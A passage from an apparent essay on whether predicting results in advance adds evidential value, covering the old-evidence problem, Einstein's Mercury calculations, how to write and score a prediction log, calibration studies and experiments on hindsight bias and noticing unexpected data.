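Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If someone knows both theories and can compute their scores, it makes no difference which data each scientist saw before building her theory. But if an outsider doesn't know the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to trust her more, because a badly overfitted theory would probably have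 failed on the second part of the data.

Counting a model's parameters is not always a good guide to whether its fit is trustworthy. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits noisy training data exactly and still does well on new cases. Researchers who work with large neural networks therefore can't judge a fit by simplicity alone, which makes a test on unseen data more useful to them.

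Most of this debate is about what an outsider should believe, which helps explain why people object so strongly to false claims of foresight. The review *State of the field* quotes a philosopher who compares lying about having predicted a result to fabricating data. The lie would be harmless if it made no difference to anyone whether the prediction came first. A dated record lets outsiders check the claim. The three premises concern the researcher's own beliefs, and she has a problem that outsiders don't, because she may be honestly wrong about what she expected.

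### Evidence that everyone already had

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised a difficulty from the other direction. Scientists often argue for new theories from facts that everyone has known for years. Garber quotes his examples: Copernicus used observations going back many centuries, Newton used laws that Kepler had published long before, and Einstein used old facts in 1915. Yet Bayes' rule seems to imply that old facts can't support anything. In its usual form the rule is

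P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E),

where T is the theory, E is the evidence and P(T | E) is the probability of T given E. If scientists are already certain of E, then P(E) is 1. So is P(E | T), because they are certain of E whatever they assume about the theory. The fraction equals 1, and P(T | E) is the same as P(T). Glymour took this problem of old evidence as a reason to reject the Bayesian account of how evidence supports theories.

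*The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) observes that this problem arises, strictly speaking, whenever people know the data before they construct or choose a hypothesis to match. Any researcher who thinks of an explanation after looking at her results faces it, just as Einstein did.

Howson proposed that scientists should use the probabilities they would have had if they had not known E. This makes the calculation work, but Fischhoff's students were bad at this when he asked them to answer as if they had not heard the outcome. For a recent experiment, the researcher can look up the number in her log instead of imagining her former ignorance. For a fact she learned at school, there is no log entry and perhaps no definite number to find.

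*The problem of old evidence*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, attributes the problem to the limits of the human intellect, not to Bayes' rule. If Einstein had finished his theory before astronomers measured Mercury's orbit, the post argues, nobody would doubt that the measurement supported him. On this view the evidence was old, but nobody had recognized what it was evidence for. That seems right, and it matters for advance predictions too, because people don't see everything that their theories imply. A researcher who gave a result 20% may discover afterwards that she overlooked a step and that her theory makes the result 70% likely. She is then entitled to use 70%. She can't tell from the record whether she has found a real implication or an excuse, but she can see that she has changed her mind, so she has to give a reason.

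### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for a little over 500 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). By 1915, astronomers had known for more than half a century that the perihelion moves faster than this, and they put the unexplained remainder at 45 seconds per century, give or take 5. On November 18 of that year, Einstein showed that general relativity adds 43. He later said that the result had given him heart palpitations.

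This case counts heavily against anyone who thinks that evidence has to be new. Einstein had no dial to turn. In general relativity, the Sun moves the perihelion on each orbit by

3π × A / (a(1 − e²)),

where A depends on the Sun's mass and the strength of gravity, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how elongated it is. Astronomers had measured all of these for other purposes. Any competent physicist could repeat the derivation and get 43, whatever Einstein had hoped or expected, so hindsight had very little to work on. A sealed envelope from 1850 containing the number 43 would have been astonishing, but the derivation would not have been any more correct.

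General relativity also predicted, before anyone had measured it, that the Sun would bend starlight by about 1.75 seconds of arc. Astronomers first measured the effect during an eclipse in 1919. Brush studied how scientists received this result and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that they did not give it extra weight for being new.

Predictivists can still count Mercury's orbit as evidence for Einstein's theory if they define prediction by how someone built the theory. John Worrall, Scerri's co-author, does this in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*. He argues that the order in time doesn't matter at all, only whether scientists needed the fact to fill in some part of the theory. In the wave theory of light, for example, they have to calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern of light and dark bands that a sodium lamp produces. The pattern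 therefore supports their figure for the wavelength only if they have other grounds for thinking that light is a wave. Einstein did not need Mercury's orbit to fix any number in his equations, so on Worrall's account the orbit supports the whole theory.

An earlier attempt at the calculation complicates this story. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes about 50 pages of calculations that Einstein and his friend Michele Besso made, mostly in June 1913, with a draft version of the theory. The draft had 1.25 in place of the 3 in the formula above, which gives about 18 seconds. They first got 1,821 seconds, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy and the formula uses the square of its mass. Einstein wrote "independently checked" next to this figure. They later found the mistake, but Einstein did not publish the corrected value, and he kept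 working on the draft theory for two more years.

Eighteen seconds falls short of 45 by more than five times the stated error. Janssen and Renn nevertheless think that Einstein was "perfectly rational" to continue, because a theory that explains part of the gap leaves room for some other effect to explain the rest. He and Besso calculated the effect of the Sun's rotation, but it was much too small and in the wrong direction. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, suggests that a second error kept his hopes up. Einstein had checked whether his equations worked in a rotating frame of reference, made several slips, including a wrong sign, and got the answer he wanted. Since the two calculations were closely related, he could reasonably hope that further terms would correct the figure for Mercury. He discovered the error in September 1915.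 In a letter that November, shortly after his success with the new theory, he listed the 18 seconds among his reasons for giving up the old one.

Einstein tolerated the same number in 1913 and treated it as a reason to reject the draft in 1915. He may have been right both times, since by 1915 he had found other faults in the draft and had something better to replace it. But the derivation showed only that the draft gave 18 seconds. He had to judge how bad that was, and he had a strong motive to be lenient. A note written before the calculation, saying how far short the figure could fall before he would doubt his equations, would have made that leniency visible. It would not have settled whether to abandon the approach, which would have been a mistake because the draft already shared much of its structure with general relativity.

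### When a dated record helps

A record of the prediction adds little when a theory is fixed and implies the result by steps that anyone can check. Someone who doubts that general relativity gives 43 arcseconds per century for Mercury's extra precession can do the calculation without knowing what Einstein expected. The same is true of a theorem about an algorithm, or a simulation whose author published the code and chose no settings after seeing the output. Some critics of preregistration build on this point. Even in these cases, it is worth writing down in advance how large a disagreement would count as a failure.

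Most hypotheses about complicated systems do not imply a specific experimental result. For example, the hypothesis that one part of a network does all of its addition does not imply any particular accuracy after a researcher switches that part off. To estimate the probability of a large drop, she has to guess whether there are backup mechanisms, how well her method works and what counts as a large drop. If she settles on 20%, that number comes from her judgment on that day, and she needs to record it because nobody can recompute it from the hypothesis.

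Flexible theories also make it useful to write predictions down first. Mayo discusses a study that compared many aspects of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several strong correlations. With 100 unrelated pairs and a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a researcher should expect about five correlations by chance. If she reports one of them with a plausible explanation, readers can't tell how many others she examined. She could tell them and correct for it, but she may not remember every comparison she tried and dropped. A list of predictions made beforehand would show which correlation she had reason to expect.

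Recording a prediction can also give a researcher a motive to tamper with the data. Dellsén (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that people who adjust a theory to fit their data have less of this motive. A researcher who has publicly given a result a 90% chance has something to lose if it doesn't appear, so she may be tempted to drop an inconvenient measurement or rerun the experiment until it does. A private note puts less pressure on her, but outsiders then can't check what she expected.

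## What to write in a prediction log and how to score it

### An entry, field by field

Suppose the researcher now wants to make a small language model better at word problems. It solves 60% of a fixed set of 500 test problems. She thinks it reads most of them correctly and then miscalculates, so she plans to train it further on plain sums. Before she starts, she writes the entry below. (All the numbers in her case are invented.)

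| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | March 3, before training starts |
| Question | How will training on sums change the share of the 500 problems that the model solves? |
| Outcomes and credences | Rises by 5 points or more: 70%. Changes by less than 5 points: 20%. None of these: 10%. |
| Resolution criterion | Average of three training runs on March 10, graded by the current grading script |
| Reasons | I read 30 wrong answers, and most had the right method and a wrong sum |
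| Credences if calculation is the weak point | 80%, 12%, 8% |
| Credences if reading is the weak point | 40%, 44%, 16% |
| What I will do next | If it rises, try a larger model. If it barely changes, train on reading instead. If neither, read 50 answers before doing anything else. |

A resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a prediction came true. In *Prediction Markets*, an essay based on years of logging predictions, Gwern recommends wording it for a suspicious reader from the opposite political camp. If the prediction were "the globe will warm by 1°F", such a reader would ask when this will happen, whether 0.9°F counts and who decides. In 2011, commentators argued about whether the United States would lose its top credit rating, but few said whether they meant at one rating agency, most or all.

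"Training on sums will help the model reason" has the same defect. The researcher can test a draft by asking which result would make her mark it false. If she can't name one, the forecast is too vague. If she finds such a forecast in her log later, she should mark it unscorable, because she will be tempted to mark it true. Gwern found that even beliefs that seemed concrete "wiggle and squirm" when judged, especially the ones that turned out wrong.

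The outcomes must be mutually exclusive and cover everything that could happen, so that exactly one occurs and the credences add up to 100%. Describing one possibility in more detail than the others can easily distort the credences. Gwern imagines someone who hears a list of ways Israel or the United States might attack Iran, gives them 15%, 5% and 15%, and ends up with a 35% chance of an attack without considering how likely peace is. It is safer to estimate the chance of the broad outcome first, then divide that percentage among the specific ways it could happen.

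"None of these" usually deserves a higher probability than people give it. In *Attribution Theory and Judgment under Uncertainty*, Fischhoff describes a study by Alpert and Raiffa in which people set upper and lower limits for quantities such as the population of Outer Mongolia. They were supposed to leave a 2% chance that the true value fell outside the limits, but about 40% of the true values fell outside them.

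To set a credence, Gwern starts with how often similar things have happened. In 2011, someone predicting whether there would be another nuclear accident as bad as Chernobyl or Fukushima by the end of 2020 could have noted that there had been two in just over 40 years. That is about one every 20 years, or about a 40% chance over nine years, which they could then adjust for newer safety rules or older reactors. The researcher could likewise count how many of her last twenty changes to the training data raised the score by 5 points.

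Another check is to ask what the prediction implies about the present. Gwern once gave a 3% chance that someone would reach 130 by 2025, then noticed that this person would already have to be 116, when the oldest living person was 115. In the researcher's case, a rise of 5 points requires the model to solve at least 25 of the 200 problems it now gets wrong, which is plausible if most of its mistakes are in arithmetic.

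The two rows of conditional credences record each theory's prediction separately. She is 75% confident that calculation is the weak point, so her overall credence in a rise is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. Her recorded reasons let her find out later which of her assumptions was wrong. The last row commits her to a response before she knows which one she will want to make.

### Two scores for one result

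On March 10, the average score is 51%. It has fallen by nine points, so the outcome is "none of these".

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a credence against the outcome. The logarithmic score depends only on the credence in the outcome that occurred:

surprise in bits = −log₂(credence in that outcome).

One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads, and each halving of the credence adds another bit. The researcher gave "none of these" 10%, so her surprise is 3.3 bits. Before the result, she could have calculated how much surprise to expect on average if her credences were right:

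0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.2 bits.

She should compare her actual surprise with the surprise she expected, because a finely divided list makes every result improbable. With 100 equally likely ranges of scores, she would expect 6.6 bits and always get 6.6. Here she expected 1.2 bits and got 3.3, which is a good reason to look more closely at the result. Even if her credences are perfect, though, this will happen in one out of ten such entries.

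The Brier score uses all the credences. For each outcome, she subtracts 1 from her credence if it occurred and 0 if it did not, squares the difference, and adds up the squares. For the actual result this gives

(0.7 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.34.

| If the outcome is | Credence | Logarithmic score, in bits | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 5 points or more | 70% | 0.5 | 0.14 |
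| Changes by less than 5 points | 20% | 2.3 | 1.14 |
| None of these | 10% | 3.3 | 1.34 |
| Average expected in advance | | 1.2 | 0.46 |

Lower is better on both scores. Someone who knew nothing and gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one third would have scored 1.6 bits and 0.67 whatever happened. For yes-or-no questions, people usually square only the error on "yes", so a credence of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A credence of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

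The Brier and logarithmic scores use squares and logarithms so that a researcher expects the best score when she writes down the credence she actually holds. Suppose she believes a claim at 70%. A simpler scheme might award her points equal to the credence she gave the true answer. She would then exaggerate, because she would expect 0.58 points for writing 70% and 0.70 for writing 100%. With the Brier score, where lower is better, she expects 0.21 for writing 70% and 0.25 for writing 90%.

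The two scores differ mainly in how they treat near certainty. If she gives an event 1% and it happens, her logarithmic score is 6.6 bits. If she had given it 0.1%, the score would be 10 bits, but her Brier score on a yes-or-no question would barely change, from 0.98 to just under 1. If she gives an event 0% and it happens, her logarithmic score is infinite. This happens when her list of outcomes has no "none of these" and the result isn't on it, because the listed outcomes already add up to 100%. The logarithmic score is better for measuring surprise, but the Brier score is more convenient for a long-term average because a single 0% forecast can't dominate it.

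Bits also make it easy to compare theories. A nine-point fall had a probability of 8% if calculation was the weak point and 16% if reading was, which is 3.6 and 2.6 bits of surprise. The one-bit difference means the result was twice as likely under the reading theory. The odds on her own theory, calculation, therefore drop from 3:1 to 1.5:1, and her credence in it from 75% to 60%. The result is a large surprise because it was unlikely under both theories, but it is only modest evidence for one over the other.

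### When a bug caused the miss

As the entry requires, she reads 50 answers. The grading script takes the last number in each answer as the solution. After being trained on sums, the model often checks its arithmetic after giving the solution, and the script marks these answers wrong. She fixes the script and, before regrading, writes a new entry giving a 75% chance that the corrected average will be at least 65%. The corrected average is 67%. The original model, which rarely added a check, still scores 60%.

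She may feel that her first prediction was really right, and want to change the outcome to "rises". She should leave the outcome as it is, because she predicted what this experiment would show with this script. Gwern makes the same point about students who miss their own deadlines and blame procrastination. They were predicting when they would finish, and could have taken procrastination into account. If bugs often make her predictions wrong, she should give "none of these" more than 10%.

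When she updates her beliefs about the model, though, she can set aside the 51% and use the corrected score if the grading fault was equally likely under both theories. She had thought a rise was 80% likely if calculation was the weak point and 40% likely otherwise, so the odds on her theory double from 3:1 to 6:1, and her credence rises from 75% to about 86%.

The review also exposes a flaw in the entry, which committed her to reading the answers only if the result was "none of these". If a different fault had raised the score by nine points, she would have celebrated and moved on to a larger model. People who look for bugs only after unwelcome results will miss the bugs that produce welcome ones. In her next entry, she should commit to reading 50 answers whatever the score is.

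### Checking calibration

One bad score does not show that a researcher is badly calibrated, and checking calibration takes more predictions than most people expect.

If 20 independent claims each have an 80% chance, 16 of them should come true on average, with a standard deviation of

√(20 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 1.8.

A perfectly calibrated person who makes 20 claims at 80% confidence will get between 13 and 19 right about 96% of the time. An overconfident person whose "80%" claims come true only 65% of the time will also land in that range about 60% of the time. With 200 claims, the calibrated person will average 160 right, give or take 6, and the overconfident one 130, so they are easy to tell apart. These figures assume that the claims are independent. Ten predictions that depend on the same faulty script may all fail together, in which case they provide little more evidence than one would.

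The usual check is to group predictions by credence and compare each group's credence with its success rate. *Prediction Calibration* (2017) criticizes this as a mix of judging charts by eye and calculating success rates for arbitrary ranges. It quotes the 2016 results of the blog Slate Star Codex, where 8 of 13 predictions at 50% came true and 12 of 21 at 60%. Perfect calibration would give 6.5 and 12.6 successes on average, with standard deviations of about 2, so these results are not evidence that the blogger predicts better when he is less sure. The 50% group can't show overconfidence anyway, because anyone who gives a claim 50% also gives its opposite 50%, and the wording determines which one counts as right.

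Without grouping her predictions, the researcher can also compare her actual Brier score with the score she should expect if all her credences are right. For yes-or-no claims at 80%, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If only 65% of them come true, she will score 0.25, as badly as if she had said 50% every time.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything, for example by flipping a coin to choose between two answers and always saying 50%. Errors can also cancel out. A commenter on Katja Grace's log, discussed below, pointed out that a forecaster who sees too few of her 80% claims coming true can fix the average by labelling some near-certainties 80% too. Each claim then has the wrong probability, but the group looks right. This would worsen her Brier score, which is a reason to track both calibration and the Brier score.

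### What long-running logs show

Grace kept a spreadsheet of predictions for four years, described in *Calibration of a thousand predictions*. On 630 predictions, mostly not about her own behavior, her credences differed from the success rates by an average of 2.95 percentage points across eleven groups. This accuracy astonished her because she had mostly pulled the numbers "out of thin air". In the group around 40%, her credences implied that 17.28 out of 45 events would happen, and 18 did.

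This is as good as anyone could hope for, because even a perfectly calibrated person would have been off by about 4 points on average by chance if the eleven groups had been of equal size. When Grace included 370 predictions about her own behavior, her average error rose to 6.25 points. She was generally overconfident that she would do things, perhaps out of optimism. She also noticed that when someone who likes to be right predicts she probably won't do something, she has a reason not to do it. A researcher's prediction that she will finish an experiment by Friday is also about her own behavior, so she should check it separately from her predictions about results.

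Gwern had recorded more than 1,600 predictions, of which fewer than 400 had come due. The early ones were overconfident at 95% and above and underconfident between 60% and 90%. Gwern also reports less hindsight bias. Gwern had given a 5% chance to Standard & Poor's lowering the US credit rating, which it did in 2011. Commentators who had readily cited the old rating then began pointing to the agencies' poor record in the housing bubble. The recorded 5% made it harder for Gwern to join them in finding the downgrade unsurprising.

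Most people don't keep going for so long. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 users of PredictionBook, a public logging website. A third of the users made just one forecast. Their average Brier score was 0.245, hardly better than always saying 50%. If they had been well calibrated, their stated confidence would have given them 0.130. The 76 users with more than 100 forecasts averaged 0.153, close to the 0.135 that calibration would have given them. This doesn't show that practice made them better. Good forecasters may be more likely to continue, and frequent users did no better on their last 50 forecasts than on their first 50.

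A good score can also come from easy questions. Suppose the researcher has 20 hard predictions with an average Brier score of 0.22. If she adds 80 near-certain predictions at 99%, such as "the training run will not crash in the first minute", her average will fall to about 0.05, though she has learned nothing about her hard predictions. Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

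Leaving out the important questions is worse. Grace's examples include whether lunch will contain fish and whether a friend will leave before she does. These are good practice, but they would not test a researcher's beliefs about neural networks. At the end of each month, the researcher can list the results that changed her plans and count how many had an entry in the log. If only two out of ten did, she can't infer much about the other eight from her calibration on everything else. She could also have the program that launches her training runs ask for a prediction first, so that the choice of questions depends less on her mood.

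### Tools

A text file or spreadsheet is enough for a log, but websites can also score predictions and remind people to enter outcomes. One of Grace's entries, a 95% prediction that she would see a friend's father that night, ends with "forgot to notice". In *Track your calibration*, Yudkowsky (2009) announced PredictionBook, a website where users enter a credence with each prediction and can check their calibration. He foresaw that people would have difficulty thinking of good short-term predictions and continuing when the results were discouraging. The company Bellroy now lists PredictionBook's code as a public archive.

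*Fatebook*'s makers describe it as in many ways a successor to PredictionBook, and users can import their old predictions. Fatebook keeps predictions private unless the user shares them, and emails a reminder when one is due. According to Beeminder's *Fatebook* help page, it also accepts questions with several possible outcomes, each with its own credence. An iPhone app, Présage, hides the original credence until the user has entered the outcome. This is sensible when the outcome takes some judgment, and a spreadsheet user can do the same by hiding a column. Whichever tool the researcher uses, she should keep her own copy of her predictions, because a site can disappear. WrongTomorrow, a site for tracking pundits, disappeared without notice, but Gwern had already copied some of its predictions.

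### Proving the date

If the researcher keeps her log private, other people have only her word for when she wrote it. The simplest way to prove the date is to publish the prediction on a site that dates posts and doesn't let her edit them. Gwern suspected the moderators of a Bitcoin forum of removing discussions of an online drug market, and publicly predicted that they would delete a particular thread. Readers could then check that the prediction came first and that the thread was gone.

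If she doesn't want others to see the prediction yet, she can publish a hash of it now and the text later. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same hash. Once she posts the text, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one she published. If the prediction is short, she should add a long random string, called a salt, before hashing. Otherwise a colleague could hash "accuracy will rise", "accuracy will fall" and so on until one of them matched.

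Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, uses this method to test a program his company built to detect growing topics in medical research. Each of the six sealed lists contains 20 topics. A topic succeeds if its yearly number of papers triples within three years and reaches at least 100. Gracia fixes the date of the data, the pool of candidate topics, the rule for success and the comparison with chance before anyone can know the result. He then hashes the list and timestamps the hash through OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors it in the public Bitcoin ledger. For the two newest lists, he also hashes each topic separately with its own salt, so he can reveal one topic without revealing the rest.

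On past data, the program picked about 14 successful topics out of 20, while random choices from the same pool gave between 4 and 5. Gracia wrote down in advance how he would interpret three possible results for the sealed lists. If they do as well as the program did on past data, the earlier test was fair. If they beat chance but fall short of that, the earlier test was too optimistic. If they don't beat chance, he promises to publish that the earlier success was an artifact. The results are due in 2029 and 2030.

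As Gracia says, a seal proves when a list existed, not that it is right. It also can't prove that there were no other lists, so someone could seal ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. Gracia declares the lists he has withdrawn, but readers have to trust that he has declared them all. He also sealed five of the six lists 14 or 15 months after their data ended in June 2025. By then the papers of 2025 were out, and because success means growth between 2024 and 2028, part of the outcome was already visible. He reports that the program uses nothing published after June 2025, but outsiders can't check this because he has not published its specification. The sixth list is a cleaner test because he sealed it about three months after its data ended in June 2026.

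## Whether predicting first helps people notice and learn

A researcher who logs her predictions can later look up what she expected. People who recommend the practice often say that predicting also reduces hindsight bias, strengthens her reaction when she is wrong, and helps her understand the result. Psychologists and physics teachers have tested all three claims, mostly on students, with uneven results.

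### Remembering the forecast

Forecasting alone gives little protection against hindsight bias. Most of the students who predicted the results of Nixon's trips still misremembered their numbers afterwards.

Davies (1987), in *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective*, tried to help people recover the view they held before they knew the outcome, such as by using notes they had made at the time. He tested steps people can take while forecasting and steps they can take when looking back, and reported that the approach reduced hindsight bias.

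Reasons seem to be an important part of a written prediction. Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias: An interaction of automatic and motivational factors?*, had some people give a reason for their first answers to questions about physical quantities and others only answer. In general, people who give a reason for a forecast remember it better and show less hindsight bias. Telling people just before they recall a forecast that they will have to justify what they remember also helps. This works better than a general warning about hindsight bias, probably because it makes people think back to their original reasoning. A researcher who rereads her reasons along with her forecast of "20%" may see again why 20% seemed sensible.

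Keeping score should leave less room for false memories, since the score depends on the probability the forecaster wrote down. It is less clear whether scoring changes how she thinks. Gwern reported less hindsight bias after years of logging predictions, but this is one enthusiast's impression without a comparison group.

### The reaction to being wrong

People's pupils widen when something surprises them, so an eye-tracker can measure surprise without asking people to report it. *When generating a prediction boosts learning* (Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge, 2018) describes an experiment that used this method with 36 students in Frankfurt. The students saw the flags of two European countries at a time. In one block of 40 pairs, they first said which country they thought had more people, and then saw the population figures. In another block, they saw the figures first and then said which country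 they would have expected to have more people. Both blocks required the same judgment, and the second gave students more time to study the answer (7.75 seconds instead of 3.5).

The students also ranked 12 countries by population before and after each block. When they predicted, their average error fell from 2.33 places to 0.90. When they judged afterwards, it fell from 2.12 to 1.11. Predicting improved their rankings by an extra 0.42 places, a respectable effect (d = 0.50). Half of that gain comes from the larger starting error when they predicted, and the final errors differed by only 0.21 places.

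After predicting, the students' pupils widened more when the figures contradicted their answer than when the figures agreed with it, a difference that did not appear when they judged afterwards. The evidence that the two blocks really differed is weaker than this suggests. The published p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if predicting makes no difference, is 0.037, but it fits a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. Before the experiment, Brod and colleagues had registered the direction they expected, so the one-sided test is defensible.

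Hindsight bias may also have distorted the comparison. When students judged an outcome after seeing the answer, it counted as unexpected only if they said they would have expected something else. A student who had been wrong but now felt she had known the answer all along would have classed a surprising outcome as expected.

Students whose pupils reacted more strongly to unexpected answers also learned more, with a correlation of 0.34. With only 33 students in this analysis, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.6.

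In a second task, the same students predicted the results of real German soccer matches, or judged them afterwards, and then tried to recall the results. Predicting improved their memory for unexpected results but not their memory overall. Their memory for expected results was slightly worse, though not reliably. Later experiments with numerical facts found a similar benefit for unexpected facts. People who judged afterwards remembered a fact less well the more unexpected it was, but people who predicted first remembered very unexpected facts well. This benefit is useful to a researcher even if her total recall is no better, because she most needs to remember the results that contradict her expectations.

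Part of the benefit may come from curiosity. Brod and Breitwieser found in *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning* that people were curious about more of the answers after making a prediction than after thinking of an example, and that they better remembered the answers they were curious about. The Frankfurt students also found predicting clearly more fun than judging afterwards, which matters because many people abandon their prediction logs.

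Adults may not need predictions to get these benefits. In *Cognitive Prerequisites for Generative Learning* (Breitwieser and Brod, 2021), 25 children and 25 university students learned facts either by predicting the answer or by giving an example first. The children remembered more after predicting, while the university students did equally well both ways. For the students, predicting may be just one of several ways to think actively about a question.

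In these experiments, people also learned the answer within seconds. Brod and colleagues note that guessing seems to help memory only if the correction comes promptly. They add that some psychologists worry people will remember a wrong guess instead of the right answer. A researcher may wait weeks for her result and spend that time making plans based on her guess. To get anything like the same effect, she will probably need to reread her written prediction when the result arrives.

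### Predicting a physics demonstration

Remembering a surprising fact is easier than understanding why it is true. In *Classroom demonstrations*, Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004) tested the understanding of 133 premedical students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. In one of the seven demonstrations, the instructor released balls on two tracks with the same start and finish, one dipping lower in the middle, so students could compare the travel times.

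Each week, some groups of students just watched the demonstration and heard the explanation. Others spent about two minutes recording a prediction first. A third set recorded a prediction, watched, and discussed the result with classmates before hearing the explanation, and the rest did not see the demonstration. The groups rotated through these conditions from week to week. At the end of the semester, a test described the same situations without mentioning that they had come up in class, and 122 students gave usable answers.

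| What students did in class | Correct outcome on the test | Correct explanation on the test | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the demonstration | 61% | 22% | 0 minutes |
| Watched | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted and watched | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Crouch and colleagues conclude that predicting takes little time and produces better understanding, but their significance tests compare each method only with not seeing the demonstration. The effect of the prediction itself is the difference between the second and third rows. If each answer is treated as independent, the 7-point gap in outcomes is about 1.6 standard errors and the 6-point gap in explanations is about 1.3. Gaps of this size arise fairly often by chance. All the figures favor predicting, and it takes only two minutes, but the experiment is weaker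 evidence for it than the paper's conclusion might suggest.

Students who chose from a list of possible outcomes predicted correctly only 26% of the time, and students who wrote their own answers did so 41% of the time. They still did at least as well on the final test as students who had never committed to a wrong answer, which gives little sign that students go on believing their wrong predictions.

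The Mazur Group's *Classroom demonstrations* reports that many students change their memory of a demonstration to match their own ideas about physics. Researchers at two large universities found that about one in five student reports of a demonstration did not match what had happened. Students were roughly 20% more likely to observe the demonstration correctly if they had predicted the outcome first, whether or not the prediction was right. Those who observed it incorrectly did not learn the concept from it.

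Predicting seems to have made the students look more carefully, rather than making them see what they had predicted. But the instructor had chosen the question, and it directed them to the part of the demonstration that mattered. A researcher has to choose her own question, and the interesting part of her data may be one she didn't ask about.

### The gorilla in the data

In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), people watched a video and counted how often one team passed a basketball. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk into the middle of the scene. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether a hypothesis can make people miss something in a dataset in the same way. They gave students made-up data on the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as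 whether men and women differed in average steps, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving.

Five of the 19 students with a hypothesis found the gorilla (26%), compared with 9 of the 14 without one (64%). Yanai and Lercher say that students without a hypothesis were "almost five times more likely" to find it, but this figure compares odds. The percentage who found it was about two and a half times as high.

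The study had 33 students, so the evidence is modest. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* reanalyzed the data and found that the results were about six times as likely if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla as they were if hypotheses make no difference. Someone who first thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 86%. The ratio drops to three if the first possibility is widened to include hypotheses helping people find the gorilla.

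The groups also differed in how much work they had. Students with hypotheses had three calculations to do before the open question, and they could do all three without drawing a plot. They may have missed the gorilla because they were tired or thought they had done enough. The experiment would better separate the effect of the workload from the effect of having a hypothesis if the other group had three equally laborious tasks without hypotheses.

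In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object that nobody can look at data without some hypothesis, since even a vague hunch about what might be interesting guides what a person measures and notices. They also consider the gorilla irrelevant to discovery, because a meteorologist who overlooks a gorilla-shaped cloud has missed nothing of scientific interest, and a real discovery is seldom obvious to everyone at a glance. In their view, the experimenters distracted the students much as a magician distracts an audience.

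Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, answer that distraction was what they wanted to test. They used the gorilla only to check whether students had plotted the data, which they regard as the first step in exploring any dataset. They add that if every expectation counts as a hypothesis, nobody ever does anything without one and the word stops being useful, so they use "hypothesis" for an idea that someone sets out to test.

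They have the stronger argument about the experiment, because an analyst who doesn't plot her data can miss outliers, clusters and mistakes in the file as well as a picture of a gorilla. But Felin and colleagues are right that a picture anyone can recognize is a poor stand-in for a discovery that takes expertise to see. They also describe an experiment in which 83% of expert radiologists searching lung scans for cancer nodules missed an image of a gorilla 48 times the nodules' size. This shows that experts miss things too, but not that they miss anything relevant to the diagnosis.

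Felin and colleagues suggest that the radiologists would presumably have found the gorilla if someone had asked them to look for anything unusual. But the experimenters gave the students with hypotheses a similar instruction when they asked what else the students could conclude, and most still missed the gorilla. An open question at the end of an assignment is evidently easy to neglect. A specific task, such as "plot every variable against every other", is harder to skip.

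### Whether a prediction narrows attention too

The physics demonstrations and memory experiments tested only what people had made predictions about, so they don't answer this question. Nobody checked, for example, whether the students who predicted which ball would arrive first were slower to notice a wobble in the track.

Like the students' hypotheses, a prediction picks out one quantity in advance. A researcher who predicts that training on sums will raise her model's score by at least 5 points may look only at the score. She is most likely to do this when the prediction comes true, just as she would have overlooked a grading fault that raised the score. Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, warn about the same moment, when the expected pattern finally appears and the researcher feels she is done.

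Some differences should make a prediction less harmful than the students' hypotheses. The students were assigned their hypotheses, and testing them was most of the work. A researcher can write a prediction in a few minutes and put it away before she explores the data. Her log entry also lists several outcomes, including "none of these", which at least reminds her that she may have overlooked something. No experiment described here measured whether these differences reduce the harm. She can limit any harm by plotting the data and reading some raw outputs before she checks whether her prediction came true.

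### Seeing what one expects

A researcher can also see what she expected in an ambiguous result. In the same article, Yanai and Lercher asked 171 computer science students how they expected wealth and happiness to be related. They then showed the students a plot of invented data and asked whether it suggested that wealth leads to happiness. Richer people were less happy in the plot as a whole but happier within each age group.

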